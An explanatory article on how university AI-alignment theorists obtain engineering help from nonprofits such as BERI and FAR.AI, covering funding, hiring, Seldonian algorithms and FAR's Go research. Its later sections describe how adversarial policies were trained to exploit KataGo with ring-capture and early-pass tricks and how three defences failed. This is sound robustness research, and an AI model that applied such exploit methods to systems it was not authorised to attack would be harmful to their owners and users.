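# University theorists and nonprofit engineers in AI alignment research

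## Why university theorists look outside for engineers

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of this research is mathematical. Theorists try to define what a trained model has learned, prove how training produces it, and propose measurements that would show whether the proofs describe real systems. Such work is the main product of a theory group, meaning a professor with students and postdocs.

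Testing a proposed measurement on a real model takes compute (processor time) and research engineers, who build and run a project's software and experiments, often as co-authors. University theorists tend to be short of both, and several have gone outside the university to get them. In a paired arrangement, a theory group does the theory and a legally separate nonprofit does the engineering. Mathematicians at the University of Melbourne, for instance, worked this way with the nonprofit Timaeus from 2023 until it merged into a larger organization in 2026.

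### From theorem to experiment and back

The Melbourne group's subject, singular learning theory (SLT), shows where engineering is needed. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models where different settings of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can produce the same behaviour. Very roughly, one of its theorems is that among settings that fit the data equally well, an idealized learner favours the less complex ones, with "complex" defined exactly. But the theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and it doesn't provide a way to calculate the complexity of a particular network.

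Somebody has to define a quantity that a researcher can estimate from a trained model. In singular learning theory (SLT) this is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how complex a model is near its current parameters. Somebody then has to write code that nudges the parameters many times and records how much worse the model gets. One successful run on a small model proves little, so the experimenter repeats the measurement on larger models and on copies saved at many points during training, and each repetition takes more compute. The experimenter then gives the results to the theorist. If the estimate jumps when the theory predicts no change, the code may have a bug, the estimate may be unreliable at that model size, or the theorem may rest on an assumption that is false of real networks. Only a false assumption is a reason to revise the theorem.

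Mathematics departments have the staff to write definitions and proofs. Computer science departments can usually produce working code for a small model, because a doctoral student can write it and a few processors can run it. Both struggle to run large experiments and to do the tedious checking afterwards that shows whether a result is a discovery or a bug.

### What stops a professor from hiring engineers

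Professors have difficulty hiring engineers themselves, first because research money comes in grants, which end. Grants are also getting harder to win, at least in the United States. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and that its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. It adds that nobody reimburses the work that goes into a failed proposal. When a grant pays an engineer's salary, that funding ends with the grant and is limited by its budget. Princeton has a large central group of research software engineers (the usual university title), but even there some projects cannot afford to keep an engineer who earns a promotion, according to *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer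 Career Ladder* (Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim, 2026).

Pay is another problem. A computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, though that compares students with employees and so exaggerates the gap for engineers. Princeton's record is better evidence. In the five years before November 2022, six engineers left for outside employers from a group that averaged 8.7 people, or about 14% a year. The university then hired a consultant, reset its salary ranges to the market and created a proper promotion path. Over the next three years it lost two people from a group averaging 28.8, or about 2% a year. Cosden and colleagues do not credit the new career path with all of that improvement, but the changes took a university-wide effort that no single professor could have ordered. A nonprofit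 can set its own salaries. The research institute FAR.AI, for example, has advertised for a *Research Engineer* at $100,000 to $190,000 a year.

Universities can also be slow to approve engineering posts. At Princeton, approving a single post could take several months because the personnel office found the roles varied and technical. After the university wrote standard job descriptions, it took weeks. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on large general-purpose models and found a median project length of 123 days, so a professor's project may end before a post is approved. By contrast, Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit, has advertised for temporary research engineers to help finish papers for one conference deadline. When FAR.AI launched in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research,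 it said it was founded because many academics wanted collaborators but lacked the "institutional framework and hiring pipeline" to take them on.

Small purchases can be as awkward for universities as salaries. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) describes a $403,890 grant from the funder (now Coefficient Giving) to a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), to support an alignment centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The funder's impression was that it is "often difficult for academic institutions to flexibly spend funds" on technical and administrative support, and it named research engineers among the people BERI might hire. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), written from inside BERI, lists tasks that are hard to do through a university administration: hiring a software engineer, taking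 on a research assistant at two days' notice, paying a monthly software subscription, and buying from a supplier the university does not support. Neither source measures these difficulties, and one funded the workaround while the other provides it. But Princeton's account of its own delays supports the point about hiring, and Princeton had no reason to favour nonprofits.

In practice, the code is usually written by students, who have theses to write. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, 1.5% were about software tools or infrastructure and 47.4% were about new algorithms, so a student who spends a year making a tool reliable is doing work that the field seldom publishes. Patra, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting*, report that NSF grant holders who build research software think funding priorities sometimes favour students over engineers,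 and that tools built by student teams are at risk once the students graduate. John (2025), in *Introducing the Kempner’s Research & Engineering Team*, writes that at universities the code then usually decays and newcomers write it again.

Compute is the obstacle people mention most, but the evidence is more mixed than the complaints suggest. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for days at a time. Of those who answered, 85% had no budget for renting more, and one described queues of two to three days. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media. By contrast, Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. They saw no strong link between compute and whether a paper's authors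 worked in universities or industry, although companies dominated the high end of processing power. Few papers include hardware details, however, and a study of accepted papers misses experiments that nobody attempted. In an older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, AI researchers named talent more often than compute as the limit on their choice of projects.

Skill and hardware are also partly interchangeable. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that training a language model with a billion parameters on four GPUs would take 41 days with ordinary settings, but 18 days with the best combination of memory and speed techniques they found. A theory group without an engineer therefore has less compute than its GPU count implies.

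Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer in 2025 that computer science in academia "is not structured to support" training a frontier model, which according to the article takes more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars and a dedicated team of expensive engineers. His point often holds, but measuring a modest model a few hundred times is a far smaller job. Hiring and purchasing rules are a bigger obstacle to that work than its cost, and universities can change those rules.

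### Universities that employ their own engineers

Some universities have hired their own engineers. Princeton created its first research software engineer post in 2016 and now has 36 engineers in 23 academic units. They are managed centrally, but professors direct their daily work. The Kempner Institute at Harvard, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has gone further and has a permanent engineering team. It began with a $500 million grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, according to the institute's *Kempner Timeline* (2026). Its cluster has grown to 1,144 GPUs, according to its *Kempner AI Cluster*. A theorist with resources on that scale has little need for an outside nonprofit. However, the institute's executive director told John that few traditional academic environments could hire such a team.

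Philanthropists have tried to spread the model. Schmidt Futures committed $40 million to software centres at four universities, or $2 million a year each for five years, GeekWire reported at the launch. Georgia Tech put its share at $11 million and planned to hire half a dozen engineers, which works out to at most about $370,000 a year per engineer over five years, including whatever else the grant buys. The centre at Cambridge employs a dozen engineers for climate science, and as a standing team they can carry a solution from one research group to another in a way that a succession of students cannot. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Better Code for Better Climate Science*, the engineers solved one group's problem of putting a machine-learning model inside a climate model, noticed other groups with the same problem, and turned the fix into a tool that national climate centres in Germany and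 the United States have adopted.

A shared centre has to ration its staff's time, though. The one at the University of Washington invited competing proposals for projects lasting one or two academic quarters and ruled out ongoing maintenance. This arrangement suits a scientist who knows what software to ask for better than a theorist whose next experiment depends on how the last one came out.

Of these university efforts, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University in Boston is the closest to alignment research. It runs large open AI models on shared hardware so that researchers elsewhere can inspect and alter the internal computations. Arjun Guha, one of the professors in charge, said in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) that the hardware costs more than most labs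 can afford and that such experiments run models in ways commercial systems do not. NSF announced $9 million for the project. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and the government had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NDIF's team page lists five professors, a principal software engineer, two research software engineers and an outreach manager, and a centre at the University of Illinois provides the computing capacity. One university has therefore used federal money to assemble much of what a theorist would otherwise seek from a nonprofit, though a visiting theorist does not get an engineer who works daily on the theorist's own problem.

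Universities therefore have good reason to employ their own engineers, and donors paid for the Harvard and Schmidt engineers much as donors pay for engineers at nonprofits. But a university, a large funder or both must make that decision, and a mathematician with an idea to try this year can seldom wait for it. No one yet knows how much in-house engineers add, either. The Sloan Foundation's *To study the impact of research software engineers on scientific project teams* (2025) describes the data on their contributions as limited, and the foundation is paying $410,958 for a study of four university teams.

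### Two questions for every case

It is hard to tell whether working with a nonprofit gets theorists past these delays, because nobody can observe how the same project would have gone without it. In January 2022, BERI asked its university collaborators, who estimated that 35% of the projects it had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their time. These effects are large, but the estimates are recollections from people receiving a free service. Only 28 of the 58 people BERI approached replied, and the survey covered every kind of help, from event planning to engineering.

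Dates are better evidence of whether engineers speed up a theory group's work. A researcher can note when the group published a definition, when working code appeared and when the first large experiment followed, then compare those intervals with the group's earlier pace or with a similar group that had no engineers. The comparison must include the months spent recruiting engineers and teaching them the theory. It can never fully isolate the engineers' effect, because the groups that attract engineers may be the ones whose ideas were ready to test.

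Integration is the degree to which experiments change the theory and theory decides which experiments are run. Joint authorship is weak evidence of it, since the theoretical and experimental halves of a paper can be independent of each other. The evidence is stronger if a theorist changed a definition, dropped an assumption or proved a new result because of a measurement, and the papers or their successive versions record the change. The best evidence that theory guided the experiments is an experiment that nobody would have thought to run without the theorem, especially if someone wrote down the expected result first. If an engineering team applied a theorist's measure to a dozen models in a month and published every result, but the theorist's next paper was the same as it would have been anyway, the experiments would have contributed nothing to the theory.

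## The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's engineers at Berkeley and Massachusetts

BERI has the simplest arrangement for pairing university researchers with nonprofit staff. A university group asks for help, BERI hires someone to provide it, and the group directs that person's work. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded the charity in 2017 to support academics who study threats to humanity's survival, and engineering was one of the many services it provided.

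In an early grant proposal, BERI (2017) listed the people it wanted to hire for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the alignment centre at the University of California, Berkeley. First on the list was a machine learning engineer, followed by others including an event coordinator, a typesetter and an illustrator. The engineer would release CHAI's software, reproduce published results in a form CHAI could use, turn theoretical algorithms into working code and measure how well they performed. BERI argued that these tasks do little for a young academic's career, but give a contractor who hopes to work in industry a finished product to point to. It planned to try people out, typically for two months, before offering them larger projects.

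BERI's director would judge each request by its likely impact and by whether somebody else could do the job. After that, the charity relied heavily on the academics. It expected them to be satisfied, and it considered their satisfaction a useful proxy for success to the extent that it trusted its choice of collaborators. It planned to record requests, satisfaction and contractors' hours, but to share these records only with funders. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging what a BERI engineer achieved.

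The charity has grown a great deal since then. In April 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants during 2025. Much of its support is still operational, whereas the Fund for Alignment Research set out to offer academics a shared technical team. BERI was hiring an assistant for ten hours a week to help a Princeton robotics laboratory with research operations, publications and outreach. It was also seeking a deputy director to handle accounting, compliance, contractors and legal coordination. The advertised duties did not include supervising engineers.

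### Engineers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI

BERI received its first large grant specifically for engineers in January 2019. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019) records $250,000 to hire machine learning research engineers, temporarily or permanently, for the collaboration with CHAI. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant because, after conversations with various professors and students, it believed that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Its one-sentence published explanation did not name a project that needed an engineer or a result by which it would judge the grant's success.

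There appears to be no published evaluation of the grant, and no public list of the engineers or what they built. One piece of CHAI software, *imitation*, closely fits BERI's 2017 job description. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) present it as a library of seven algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. They compared the code's performance with earlier results and wrote automated tests that cover 98% of it. The paper's ten authors list affiliations with Berkeley, FAR.AI and ETH Zurich, but none lists BERI. An author list can omit an engineer who contributed code and left, so the paper is not good evidence of whether BERI's engineers worked on the library.

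Later grants are only weak evidence of how the engineers fared. Good Ventures describes a follow-up grant of $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, including one year of support for machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll. A funder that thought the first hires had failed would probably not have paid for more technical staff. However, Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a still later grant of $500,000 that went on stipends, software and compute for interns. CHAI may have found interns more useful than engineers, or it may have found engineers elsewhere.

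### How a Seldonian algorithm works

Much more is public about the engineer BERI hired for the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), because his work led to a paper and free software. The theory behind his work had already appeared in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), in which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues proposed a way to design machine learning algorithms that let users set limits on harmful behaviour. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

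An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the model that scores best on some objective, such as accurate prediction. A user who wants to prevent a particular harm can add a penalty for it to the objective, but then has to work out how large the penalty should be. That takes expertise or extra analysis that may be beyond a doctor or a loan officer. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user states the harm and the acceptable risk of it, and the algorithm's designer has to make sure the risk stays within that limit.

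Write D for the training data, a for the algorithm and a(D) for the model that the algorithm returns. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, arranged so that any value above zero is unacceptable, and a small probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose a lender wants approval rates for men and women to differ by no more than 15 percentage points. Then g is the absolute difference between the two rates, minus 0.15. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm must have at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks this rule. The randomness comes entirely from the data, so if many lenders each collected a fresh dataset and ran the algorithm, no more than about one in twenty would get an unfair model. This does not mean that any one model treats people unfairly 5% of the time.

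The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a single candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the later test. It then runs the candidate on the other part and calculates an upper bound that the true g will exceed with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split is essential because a search through thousands of possible models will turn up some that look harmless on the data by luck, and testing the winner on the same data would repeat the mistake. A user who keeps adjusting a failed candidate and retesting it on the same held-out data will also lose the guarantee, since some candidate will eventually pass by chance.

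Here is the safety test with numbers. Let δ = 0.05, and suppose that the held-out data give an average of −0.05 for g, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A common way to calculate the upper bound uses Student's t-test:

upper bound = average + t × (standard deviation ÷ √n),

where n is the number of held-out points and t is about 1.65 for large samples. With 1,000 points the second term is about 0.026, so the bound is −0.024 and the candidate passes. With 100 points t is about 1.66 and the second term grows to 0.083. The bound is then +0.033 and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The candidate may be just as harmless in the second case, but 100 points are too few to show it.

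The t-test treats the average as if it followed a bell curve, which is nearly true for large samples but seldom exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on such reasonable but false assumptions. A strict version of the algorithm can use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independent measurements that stay within known limits. If each measurement of g must lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.077 to the average at 1,000 points. The bound becomes +0.027, so the candidate that passed the t-test fails. It would need about 2,400 points to pass, compared with about 270 under the t-test. A user with little data may never get a model from the strict version but often will from the t-test version, whose guarantee is only approximate.

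Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two sexes within 0.05 grade points of each other, with roughly 95% probability. In a second experiment, the algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized that outcome. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find a better treatment from one to five months of data.

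These results concern harms that a user can define and measure. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not give machines human-like values or prevent behaviour that the user never considered. It covers only part of alignment, because many of the failures that worry alignment researchers are ones nobody thought to specify.

### From a published algorithm to a toolkit

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave BERI $250,000 for a developer's salary for 12 months to build a library for Philip Thomas, the UMass professor who led the 2019 paper (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, thought the Seldonian framework usefully focused on real safety concerns, but he was less excited about the existing algorithms. His main worry was that Thomas had very little experience hiring and managing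 research engineers. Hubinger and BERI both gave Thomas some help with this.

BERI then advertised for a full-time engineer to make Seldonian algorithms easier for researchers and companies to use, and expected the core functions to take no more than a year. A reader asked where AI safety researchers had discussed the value of such work. BERI knew of no such discussion and suggested that the fund's decision might count as evidence. This is consistent with BERI's 2017 plan to choose collaborators carefully and then rely on other people's judgement of the research.

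The engineer, Austin Hoag, says he built software to find and classify galaxies in telescope images as a postdoctoral researcher in astrophysics, then worked as a software developer at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute. He later became lead engineer of the Seldonian Toolkit, which he, Kostas and colleagues describe in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023). Hoag, the first author, is affiliated with BERI in the paper, and the other four authors, including Thomas, are from UMass. They credit three NSF grants and a gift from BERI.

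The toolkit has a core library, a library for experiments and a browser-based graphical interface. The core library, the Engine, carries out the steps described above. In Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, the user asks for a straight line through 1,000 artificial data points and requires its mean squared error to lie between 1.25 and 2.0, with 90% confidence in each limit. Ordinary fitting would reduce the error to about 1, so the lower limit deliberately conflicts with accuracy. The Engine chooses a line using 400 points and tests it on the rest, where the error is about 1.61. The upper bounds for the two constraints are −0.24 and −0.27, both below zero, so the Engine returns the line. The tutorial uses the t-test, so the example is quasi-Seldonian.

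The Experiments Library repeats such runs many times to show how the constraints affect performance. Hoag and colleagues demonstrate it on artificial house prices in two postal districts, with a rule that predictions must be about equally accurate in both. Ordinary linear regression broke the rule every time, while the Seldonian models never did but were less accurate overall. The Engine needed about 1,000 data points before it returned a model. In the graphical interface, users build constraints by dragging blocks together or by starting from one of five common definitions of fairness.

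Judging by public dates, it took roughly one to two and a half years to get from BERI's advertisement to the toolkit paper. The fund paid that round of grants between July and December 2021, BERI advertised once it had secured the money, and the paper appeared in 2023. Some of the code may have come out earlier, although the UMass group's news page, *AI Safety Research*, does not mention the toolkit in entries that run to September 2022. It is hard to say whether the work was quick without comparing it to a similar library that a professor built with students alone.

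There is little evidence that the toolkit is used outside the university. When the paper appeared, six groups of UMass graduate students were applying it to different problems and sending the developers feedback. That was a sensible first trial, but the students worked close to the developers, and no count of outside users seems to be public. The theory has spread further. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which proposes a different way to limit risk, still compares its approach with Seldonian algorithms. It also notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate a model that somebody else has already trained. Hoag and colleagues made it easy to bring in model designs from popular software libraries, but the Engine then trains a new model. That is a serious restriction when a few companies train the largest models and everyone else uses them ready-made.

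It is also unclear who maintains the toolkit today. BERI had said that any extension of the engineer's post would depend on raising more money. According to the project's site, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a version of the interface that would let beginners train and evaluate models without programming is planned for future releases. The paper also described plans to support more machine learning libraries. A charity can get software written by hiring for a fixed term, but maintaining it takes a salary that continues after the first release. Universities have the same difficulty with code written by students.

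### What the faculty still had to decide

This project suited an outside engineer because the theory was already an algorithm, so an astrophysicist who could write reliable software could start work without inventing any learning theory. The 2019 paper had set out the inputs, the order of the steps and the possible outputs, and its authors had already run versions for predicting numbers, sorting cases into categories and making sequences of decisions. Hoag and colleagues describe their toolkit as a usable implementation of the algorithm and say that the algorithm itself is not a contribution of their paper.

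An engineer can also use the guarantee to check the code. With δ = 0.05, they can create artificial data for which the true value of g is easy to calculate, then run the software on 1,000 fresh datasets. The software should return a rule-breaking model no more than about 50 times. If it does so 120 times, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The t-test might be a poor approximation for those data, but if the failures continue after a switch to Hoeffding's inequality, the code has a bug. Singular learning theory is less useful for checking code, because a surprising measurement does not always indicate a bug.

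Some decisions still needed people who understood the statistics. In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, the designer must decide which definitions of g users may choose from, and a wider choice can mean less precise estimates. Suppose the lender's held-out data contain 500 men and 500 women, with approval rates of 50% and 42%. A general-purpose program can handle almost any formula by putting a separate range around each rate, sharing the 5% risk between them, and assuming the worst combination. This method gives a possible gap of about 18 points, so the model fails the 15-point rule. A test designed for the difference between two rates gives about 14 points, so the same model passes. An engineer can program either method, but deciding how much extra data a more flexible interface is worth is a research question.

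BERI's model let the professors choose what the toolkit was for. Its five ready-made constraints all concern fairness, and the paper's main examples are loans and house prices, although users can also write safety constraints. These examples were natural for a group that had worked on discrimination for years, but they are some distance from the catastrophic risks that most concerned the fund that paid for the engineer.

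There is little sign that the toolkit changed the theory in return. The UMass group's news page lists a dozen papers on Seldonian algorithms and closely related methods between July 2020 and September 2022, including one for populations that change after training and one with machine-checked proofs. The group was already producing theory at a good rate before the toolkit paper appeared, but it lacked software that outsiders could use, which BERI's engineer supplied. The Experiments Library could still influence later theory, for example by showing which constraints need impractical amounts of data, but no published theorem or revised definition clearly came from it.

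## The Fund for Alignment Research: a shared technical team that became a research institute

The Fund for Alignment Research (FAR, now FAR.AI) kept its own team of engineers from its launch in July 2022, whereas BERI hired engineers at a professor's request. FAR recruited, trained and managed the engineers, then lent them to researchers who had a project but too few people to carry it out. In its launch post, FAR described BERI as providing "operations as a service" and itself as providing "a technical team as a service". FAR also worked mainly with individual researchers, while BERI worked mainly with whole labs.

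With a standing team, professors such as Philip Thomas don't have to manage engineers themselves, and the team's members can carry code and experience from one project to the next. But FAR said that if demand exceeded its team's capacity, it would favour the agendas it found most promising, so a theorist whose ideas it doubted might get no engineers.

### The first users, and what the engineers earned

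FAR's first users were its own leaders. Ethan Perez had just finished a doctorate at New York University, Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons were doctoral students at Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was one at Columbia. FAR was also testing the service with the labs of two professors, David Krueger at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley. Steinhardt later helped found his own nonprofit, and no results of these trials seem to be public. The early projects are therefore better evidence of what engineers could do for FAR's leaders than of what they could do for outside professors.

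The service was free at first, funded by philanthropists. FAR planned to charge heavy users at cost, using their existing grants or new ones it would help them raise. Open Philanthropy gave $425,800 for salaries and equipment so that Perez could hire and supervise four engineers, or about $106,000 per engineer. It later added $463,693 over 18 months for Perez's projects on misaligned language models. Open Philanthropy dates its earlier support to October 2021, so Perez had money for this work before FAR publicly offered engineers to anyone else.

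In an advert from about early 2024, *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, FAR.AI offered $80,000 to $175,000 a year, a range it has since raised. The organisation promised engineers authorship on papers and expected everyone on a project to help shape the research, analyse the results and write them up. Engineers therefore gained a publication record and were hard to tell apart from researchers. According to the launch post, communications staff could expect either co-authorship or an acknowledgement.

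### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

FAR's best-documented early project was an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search procedure to look ahead through possible replies. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and KataGo plays better than any human at a few hundred.

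KataGo learned by playing against itself. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters.

The adversary also looks ahead, alternating between its own moves and KataGo's. At its own turns it explores the move c with the highest value of

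V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions reached through c, and P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c. N is the number of positions explored so far from the current position, and n(c) is the number explored after c. Both counts leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. The constant α controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for a plausible move that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n(c) grows.

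Most Go programs model the opponent's turns with their own network. The adversary instead samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Simulating the full search would fix that, but the computation required would grow in proportion to KataGo's visits, and the simpler method proved good enough.

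An adversary trained only against strong opponents would lose every game and learn little, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones once it won more than half its games. After it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's search visits in steps to 131,072.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When the team repeated the training against this patched KataGo, a quite different attack emerged. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above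 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly lie between about 58% and 84%. Even so, more search is an impractical defence, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

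### Who did what on the Go project

The idea and much of the code came from the universities. Michael Dennis at Berkeley inspired the project by constructing a board position that fooled KataGo, and Yawen Duan, also at Berkeley, ran some of the first experiments. Tony Wang, a student at MIT, invented the adversary's search method, programmed it and ran many of the experiments. Gleave, who belonged to both Berkeley and FAR, managed the project, suggested starting with weak opponents and wrote the core of the paper. Berkeley professors Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell gave guidance.

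FAR's staff helped develop the research as well as run it. Nora Belrose programmed the rule against early passing, and Tom Tseng trained adversaries against the patched KataGo and ran many of the evaluations. The ring attack, the paper's main result, emerged from that training. Joseph Miller built the website that displays the games and a dashboard for the team. The roles of university theorist and nonprofit engineer overlapped, since Wang wrote the code for the central idea and Gleave worked on both sides.

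Wang and colleagues estimate that training the ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on the V100, an older chip, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A university group with eight V100s would have needed about nine months for that run, and eight GPUs was the top of the typical range in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. But an earlier version with about half the training already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so a patient academic group could have found the weakness with less compute.

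The work also moved quickly. A first version of the paper appeared in November 2022, four months after FAR's launch, and by mid-December KataGo's developer, David Wu, was training the program against the ring attack. ICML, a leading conference, published the paper in its proceedings the following year. But the early experiments at Berkeley may have predated FAR, so the first version could have taken longer than four months.

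The Go study is a better test of FAR's engineering than of its value to theorists, because no theory group was waiting for its results. It was still relevant to theory. Mathematicians have proved that idealized forms of self-play settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that in games like Go, as players get stronger, they should increasingly beat everyone whom weaker players beat. Wang and colleagues found a clear exception. Their adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This does not refute the proofs, because KataGo's training differs from the idealized version. The project produced neither the proofs nor a revised theorem.

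### Three defences that failed

The follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), came closer to testing an explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three ways to protect KataGo and found new attacks on all of them.

Wu defended KataGo by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new version of the adversary that won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, using a larger, more oblong ring. They also found an unrelated trick that led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones for no benefit.

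They then alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to break the new defence. After nine rounds KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although its training had used only 26% as much compute as KataGo's. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train on.

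The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches, might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that reached about the level of top human players, but a ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause and that self-play was a likely one, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. This was good integration of ideas and engineering because Wu's hypothesis determined an expensive experiment that then tested it, even though the hypothesis was informal and Wu was a programmer outside both FAR and the universities.

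Roles also shifted between the two papers. Tseng was one of several engineers on the first, but wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments for the second, with Wang, the MIT student, now advising alongside Pelrine and Gleave. FAR.AI paid Tseng, while Wang and Pelrine had outside funding.

### From lending engineers to hiring research leads

Gleave wrote in 2022 that FAR might eventually bring some or all research leads in-house, although he reported a fair amount of demand for the team as it was. That December, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* recorded $625,000 for an organization that would "incubate and accelerate research agendas", with no mention of lending engineers.

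By December 2023, FAR.AI was doing most of its research in-house, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It had five technical staff on a team of about 12 and had produced 13 papers since its launch. It still worked with outside researchers and had built a computing cluster, codenamed flamingo, that partner organizations could use.

Some work under outside leads continued with two Open Philanthropy grants, neither of which was for a shared team of engineers. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $645,750 for the expenses of independent researchers whom Perez would mentor. Open Philanthropy (2024) then announced another $2.4 million for the same purpose, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists the second grant at $680,000 after a revision in September 2025.

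FAR.AI also began funding other researchers. In June 2024 it received $12 million for this purpose, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes support for academics and independent researchers, but only those whom trusted experts nominate, because the organization has little capacity to evaluate proposals. One grantee, Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, is studying how to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go.

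The organization has since grown much larger. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced that it would expand its research team from 15 to more than 30 within a year. According to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, its in-house team develops new techniques, its grants and events build a wider field around them, and it tests the best ideas on models close to the most advanced. It then tries to persuade AI companies and governments to adopt them. *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit* lists two programmes for outside researchers, a coworking space and the grants. Neither programme supplies engineers.

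In 2022 researchers brought their own agendas and FAR supplied people to carry them out. In April 2026 FAR.AI advertised for a *Research Lead* (2026) who would set an agenda, build an in-house team and direct millions of dollars to outside researchers extending that agenda. A professor who works with FAR.AI is now more likely to be helping with its programme than getting help with their own.

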